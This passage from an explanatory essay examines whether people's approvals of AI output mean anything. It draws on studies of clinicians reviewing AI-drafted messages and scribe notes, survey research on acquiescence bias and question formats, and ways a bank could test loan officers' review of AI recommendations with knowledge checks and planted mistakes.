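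Clinicians also seem to choose the better drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded. This suggests that clinicians were reading the drafts, but the difference could also arise if drafts for simple questions were both easier to use and less likely to contain errors.

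A few subtle errors were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. The largest increase was 1.1 percentage points, for failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care. That is one or two drafts in 132, too few to show that clinicians overlook this kind of error more than others.

### What an unedited note can tell us

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, which the doctor normally has to sign. Signing is closer to ticking the loan officer's box. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes. According to Medical Economics (2026), 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors, and doctors signed nearly 15% without any edits. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes.

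As with police reports, a doctor who signs a note without editing it may still have read it, and one who fixes a typing error in the first line may not have read the rest. If the unedited notes were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, about 60 of them would have had one over the two months. The true number is probably lower, as doctors presumably left the better drafts alone.

British family doctors vary widely in how often they say they correct notes written by AI scribes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 users of AI scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of their notes and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. This could reflect stable differences between people, as we would expect from a response style, or differences in their scribes, patients and standards.

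Whether a light check is sensible depends on how often the notes are wrong, and even specialists can't agree on that. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected 13,678 possible errors in notes from three scribes already in use. They kept the 5,898 that passed a filter for importance and told two AI models to refute as many of those as they defensibly could. Only 618 survived, and two clinicians judged separate samples. Between 28% and 97% of the notes contained an error, depending on the standard, so a doctor deciding how carefully to read can't work out the odds of a mistake.

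Review can work well when people do it. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the doctor has to notice that something is missing. To do that, she has to remember the consultation as well as read the draft.

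Checking takes time as well. In one simulation in the review, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that adds up to an hour and a half.

### Does it matter who asks?

None of these experiments varied who asked for approval, so they can't test whether people approve out of deference. A doctor may send a faulty draft because she trusts the hospital that chose the software, or because she is in a hurry.

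The closest evidence comes from Böhme and Köpsell, who also found that fewer people consented when the dialog asked politely or when the button text indicated that the decision was voluntary. If people agreed with software out of courtesy, the polite request should have increased consent. Böhme and Köpsell think politeness has a small positive effect, but that people's automatic reaction to familiar-looking dialogs outweighs it.

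This suggests that courtesy is not a major reason people click "accept". But a polite stranger has no authority over the user, whereas the loan officer's confirmation box comes from his employer, and his manager may expect the file by five o'clock.

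## Would another wording or response format tell more?

Acquiescence bias arises when people are asked to agree with a statement, so an obvious remedy is for survey researchers to ask item-specific questions instead. The answers to these questions describe the thing being measured. For example, respondents might rate their health from excellent to poor.

Item-specific questions may also work better because agree/disagree answers can be ambiguous, which is a separate problem from yea-saying. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, point out that people might disagree with "my health is good" because their health is worse than good or because it is better. Some people also use "strongly disagree" to describe an extreme case, while others use it to say how sure they are.

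### How much better are the answers?

Saris and colleagues ran four experiments in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of people across Europe. Respondents answered three questions on a topic in one format, then answered them again about an hour later. The researchers randomly assigned the version each respondent got the second time, and in nearly every case it was in a different format.

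If people's answers in one format poorly predict their answers to the same question in another, at least one format is measuring their opinion badly. If answers to different questions are more alike within a format than across formats, people are probably reacting to the format as well as to the questions. The researchers used these patterns to estimate:

*quality = reliability × validity*

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error. Validity is the share of that non-random variation that comes from people's opinions rather than from how they handle the format. Quality is the product of the two. With a reliability of .74 and a validity of .65, quality is .48, so opinions explain about half of the variation in answers.

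| Topic | Countries | Quality, item-specific | Quality, agree-disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients | 14 | .74 to .76 | .18 to .40 |
| Respondents' own jobs | 10 | .76 to .82 | .58 to .64 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | .76 to .89 | .44 to .51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | .76 to .81 | .21 to .47 |

(These are averages across countries. The questions about jobs used a scale from "not at all true" to "very true" instead of degrees of agreement.)

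The first row leaves out a question on whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. The item-specific version of that question had a quality of .21, while one of the agree-disagree versions reached .48. Saris and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what doctors were hiding. A better format can't give people that knowledge, and a lack of knowledge also seems to explain much of the acquiescence on unfamiliar rumours.

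Some of the advantage in the table comes from the order of the questions. The item-specific questions about admitting immigrants scored .85 to .89 when they came first, but .76 or .77 when people answered them again later. It is fairer to compare those later scores with the agree-disagree questions that other people answered at the same stage, which scored .44 to .51, but the difference is still large.

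The immigration questions also differed slightly in meaning between the two formats. In the item-specific version, respondents chose whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no immigrants, while the agree-disagree statements said that it should allow "more". Someone who wants the country to keep admitting many people, but no more than now, would look favourable in the item-specific format and unfavourable in the agree-disagree format. Because all three statements said "more", this difference would have appeared in the analysis as an effect of the format.

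As with the Finnish study of issue positions, these figures describe variation between people, so they can't show how large the wording gap is. Saris and colleagues say their results could come from acquiescence or from people interpreting the agree-disagree scale differently. In the experiment about jobs, validity was close to 1 in every format, and the whole difference between formats came from random error. A steady habit of yea-saying would not produce that pattern.

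Adding answer options to the agree-disagree scale lowered its quality. For questions about the effects of immigration, average quality fell from about .45 with five options to .27 with eleven.

### When the new format made no difference

*Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) compared agree-disagree questions with item-specific ones, using two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study that had asked about political efficacy (people's sense that they can influence politics) in both formats. The item-specific questions were no more reliable or valid, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. Lelkes and Weiss concluded that either agree-disagree questions do no harm or item-specific questions don't fix it.

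The conflict is partly about what "valid" means. Lelkes and Weiss checked whether answers were related to other measures in the expected way, whereas Saris and colleagues estimated how much the format distorted them. Acquiescence can make a poor measure do well on Lelkes and Weiss's test, because it inflates the correlations between agree-disagree measures. Yea-sayers also give consistent answers, which makes the measure look reliable.

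Kuru and Pasek's experiment on Facebook use supports this explanation. Once they adjusted for the effect of the format, the agree-disagree questions looked less reliable and less valid, while the item-specific questions did not. However, the polling company Ipsos (2022) points out that such comparisons often change the type of scale as well as the question format. Agreement scales usually run between two opposites, while item-specific scales usually run from none of something to a lot of it.

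*Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions* (Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021) reviews 20 experiments that compared the formats, though not every experiment measured every outcome.

| What researchers measured | Item-specific better | Agree-disagree better | No consistent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Reliability | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Freedom from acquiescence | 4 | 0 | 4 |

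A count like this gives a survey of 23 countries the same weight as an experiment with 64 people. The small experiment, reported in *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers* (Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues, 2019), found agree-disagree questions more reliable and neither format more valid. The interviewers read the questions aloud without showing people the answer options, and people had trouble remembering the item-specific options, which kept changing between questions. On some questions, they favoured the last option they heard. These problems would be smaller on a screen.

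Item-specific questions are the safer choice because they often give better answers and rarely give worse ones. But half of the experiments that tested whether they reduce acquiescence found no reduction, so removing the word "agree" may not solve the problem.

Item-specific answers seem to hold people's attention when they change from question to question. According to the 2021 review, Höhne and Lenzner tracked people's eyes and found that they looked equally hard at the question in both formats, but looked longer and more often at item-specific answers, which changed with each question, than at agree-disagree answers, which stayed the same. In another experiment, Höhne and colleagues kept the answers constant in both formats, and people spent equal time on each. A loan officer who sees the same three answers on 40 files a day would probably soon stop reading them, even if they were item-specific.

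### Stating both sides, or reversing some statements

For questions about misinformation, the American National Election Studies have recently tried showing people two opposite claims, asking which is more likely to be true, and then asking how confident they are. Hill and Roberts expect this to reduce acquiescence more than the usual formats do, though they think the confidence question may still need a statistical correction. The method takes two questions instead of one, and people who don't know the answer have to choose a claim before they can say they are unsure.

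Hill and Roberts also tried a multiple-choice format but found no evidence that it was better. Researchers have to decide which alternatives to offer, and they have no true figure to check the results against.

Reversing half the statements in a questionnaire takes less work, but people find reversed statements hard to answer. In the experiment about doctors, statements that doctors "usually" do something had a quality of .37 to .40, compared with .18 to .20 for statements that they "rarely" do it. An earlier paper, *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005), also found that agree-disagree statements containing "not" were less reliable.

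Reversing half the statements doesn't reveal a yea-sayer's opinion either. Someone who agrees with five statements praising doctors and five criticising them gets a neutral score, but Saris and colleagues see no reason to think such people hold neutral views.

Reversing a statement can produce a gap in the opposite direction from the one acquiescence would cause. Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues, in *Cognitive Processes in Answering Contrastive Survey Questions*, report that people are more likely to say no to "This policy is bad" than yes to "This policy is good". One possible reason is that people who find a policy mediocre can say no to both. If 40% think it good, 20% mediocre and 40% bad, then 40% will agree that it is good and 60% will disagree that it is bad. If acquiescence created a 20-point gap the other way, the two would cancel and the comparison would show no sign of it.

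### Three other ways to ask the loan officer

Reversing the wording of the box wouldn't help the bank, since an officer who has to tick it to continue would tick either version. The bank could instead ask what he did: read only the recommendation, checked it against the payslips and bank statements, or neither. These options are more specific than "reviewed". An officer who read only the AI's three reasons could then answer truthfully, and the bank could see how often officers do that.

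But he can still choose "checked" every time. Although there is no statement to agree with, one answer obviously looks best, so a wish to look good could replace acquiescence. If choosing "read only the recommendation" leads to a reprimand, hardly anyone will choose it. The bank may not want honest answers either, since each such admission could become evidence that a person wasn't meaningfully involved in the decision.

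Shuffling the three answers would catch some empty responses. An officer who always clicks in the same place would report each answer about a third of the time, regardless of the case. Shuffling wouldn't catch an officer who looks for the word "checked". If the question takes five seconds each time, an officer would spend just over three minutes a day on it.

The second option is to drop the claim about reviewing and ask for a decision. The officer would accept, change or reject the recommendation, with nothing selected in advance. People with a real choice don't always approve what software proposes. Claude Code users, for example, rejected 39% of plans. The bank would learn how often its officers depart from the AI's recommendations, and officers who hadn't reviewed a recommendation wouldn't have to say they had.

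It would not learn whether they looked at the evidence, because an officer can accept every recommendation without reading it. A tired officer will also be tempted to accept if accepting takes one click but rejecting requires a written reason. Requiring a reason for both would make the effort more equal, but at 20 seconds a case it would take 13 minutes a day, and he might paste in the same sentence each time.

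The third is to ask something that only a person who has opened the documents would know. If the AI's summary leaves out the applicant's monthly take-home pay, the software could ask for it and offer four figures. An officer who hasn't seen a payslip will guess right a quarter of the time, so if everyone who looked answers correctly:

*share correct = share who looked + (share who didn't look ÷ 4)*

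If 70% of answers are correct, 60% of the officers looked and a quarter of the other 40% guessed right. This is much better evidence than a tick, but it proves only that the officers who looked saw one number. An officer could open the payslip, find the figure and close it again. The bank should ask about details that matter to the decision, so that finding the answer is part of the review, and vary those details so that officers can't learn where to look.

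This option takes the most work of the three. At 30 seconds a case, it would take 20 minutes a day, and someone would have to write the questions. If an AI wrote them, it might misread the same payslip it misread for the recommendation, and then an officer who read the payslip correctly would be marked wrong.

### Measuring confirmations with planted mistakes

Even a correct answer about the payslip doesn't show that the officer would notice a bad recommendation. To find out, the bank could plant some. For example, it could copy an old application, change the applicant's monthly income in the AI's summary from £2,800 to £1,800, and have the software recommend a refusal. An officer who compared the summary with the payslip could catch the mistake. No applicant would suffer if the officer missed it, because nobody is waiting for the loan.

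A confirmation is informative only if officers confirm correct recommendations more often than wrong ones. Suppose the AI is wrong on 2% of real applications and officers confirm 95% of its correct recommendations.

| Planted mistakes that officers confirm | Wrong recommendations among all those confirmed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

In the first row, confirmed recommendations are wrong exactly as often as the rest, so confirmation means nothing. In the last row, confirmation removes nine-tenths of the errors. This calculation assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones, but Draft One's squirrels, for example, are much easier to spot than most real errors.

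A record of which documents the officer opened would help show whether he missed a mistake because he hadn't looked. The bank should also be slow to judge individuals. If an officer catches 8 of 20 planted mistakes, his true rate could easily be 20 points higher or lower than 40%. With 400 planted mistakes across a team, the margin is about 5 points.

Planted mistakes may also make officers more careful. In the earlier example, checking saved the officer time only if the AI was wrong on more than 2% of applications. If the AI is wrong on 1%, planting mistakes in another 2% would make checking worthwhile, provided that missing a planted mistake causes him as much trouble as missing a real one. That means about four planted cases a week, or 20 minutes of checking. But the bank would be measuring how officers behave when they expect to be tested, and it couldn't assume they would stay as careful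 once the tests stopped.

The same method could show which wording works best. The bank would randomly assign each officer the original box or one of the three alternatives, then compare the share of planted mistakes each group caught. To reliably tell a 40% catch rate from a 50% one, it would need roughly 400 planted cases for each wording, and more if some officers are much more careful than others. With 20 officers each getting four planted cases a week, the test would take about 20 weeks.

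### Can a declaration change what people do?

A declaration might be useful even if the bank learns nothing from it, because making it could prompt people to behave better. In 2012, Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form rather than the bottom. The declaration in their first experiment began "I declare that I carefully examined this return", which is very close to "I have reviewed this recommendation". Governments spent time and money putting the idea into practice.

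Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, a team that included the original researchers, later ran six studies with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing first (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, 2020). One study closely repeated the original experiment, with 1,235 people instead of 101. Signing first didn't significantly reduce the share of people who cheated, how much they cheated or the expenses they claimed.

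Kristal and colleagues also found a problem in the original field experiment, which had asked insurance customers to report their cars' mileage. Before the experiment, customers who signed at the top had odometer readings averaging about 15,000 miles lower than those of customers who signed at the bottom. Random assignment should have made the two groups nearly identical. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

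So the bank has no reason to expect that moving its box to the top of the page will make people more honest. But these studies mainly compared two positions for a signature, and Kristal and colleagues make no claim about whether signing is better than not signing. Zickfeld and colleagues' trial of 21 honesty oaths is more relevant to that question because it included people who took no oath. Only some of the oaths worked, so the content of a declaration may matter more than its place on the form. The bank's lawyers are unlikely to guess the best wording, since even the 44 researchers who proposed, evaluated and selected the oaths couldn't predict which would be most effective.

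Even a successful oath might not help much. In the earlier example, officers ticked the box on 95% of the files they hadn't reviewed, and 61% of all ticks reflected a review. If an oath lowered that 95% by 8.5 points, as much as the best oath raised tax compliance, the share of ticks that reflected a review would rise only to 63%. An oath would help more if it made officers do the review, but these experiments can't show whether it would. Honesty cost their participants some money, whereas a loan officer has to do several minutes' work on every file.

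### Could language models test the wording?

Testing statements on people is slow, so a software company might ask language models to play the users. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives a reason for caution. Braun asked five models classification questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, changing only the form of the question. People tend to answer "yes", but in English the models tended to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

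His figures may fit a reluctance to accept the claim in the question better than a preference for the word "no". In the English tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the first option 63% of the time when the question offered both, for example "valid" or "void". When asked whether the clause was valid, it said "yes" only 37% of the time. When asked whether it disagreed that the clause was valid, it said "no", which means accepting the claim, 43% of the time, but consistency with the first question required 63%. The other four models also accepted the claim less often in both cases than when they were offered both options. However, the models may also have favoured whichever option came first in the original question.

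Either way, the models Braun tested, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, didn't reproduce human yea-saying, and he found no clear pattern in German or Polish. Newer models may answer differently. A company could check this by giving a model pairs of opposite statements that people have already answered and comparing the results. Even a model that matched people's answers would be a doubtful substitute for the loan officer, because whether he ticks the box without reviewing a file may depend on how many files he has already read that day and how soon he wants to go home. Models could still help the bank find ambiguous words such as "reviewed" before it shows the statement to anyone.
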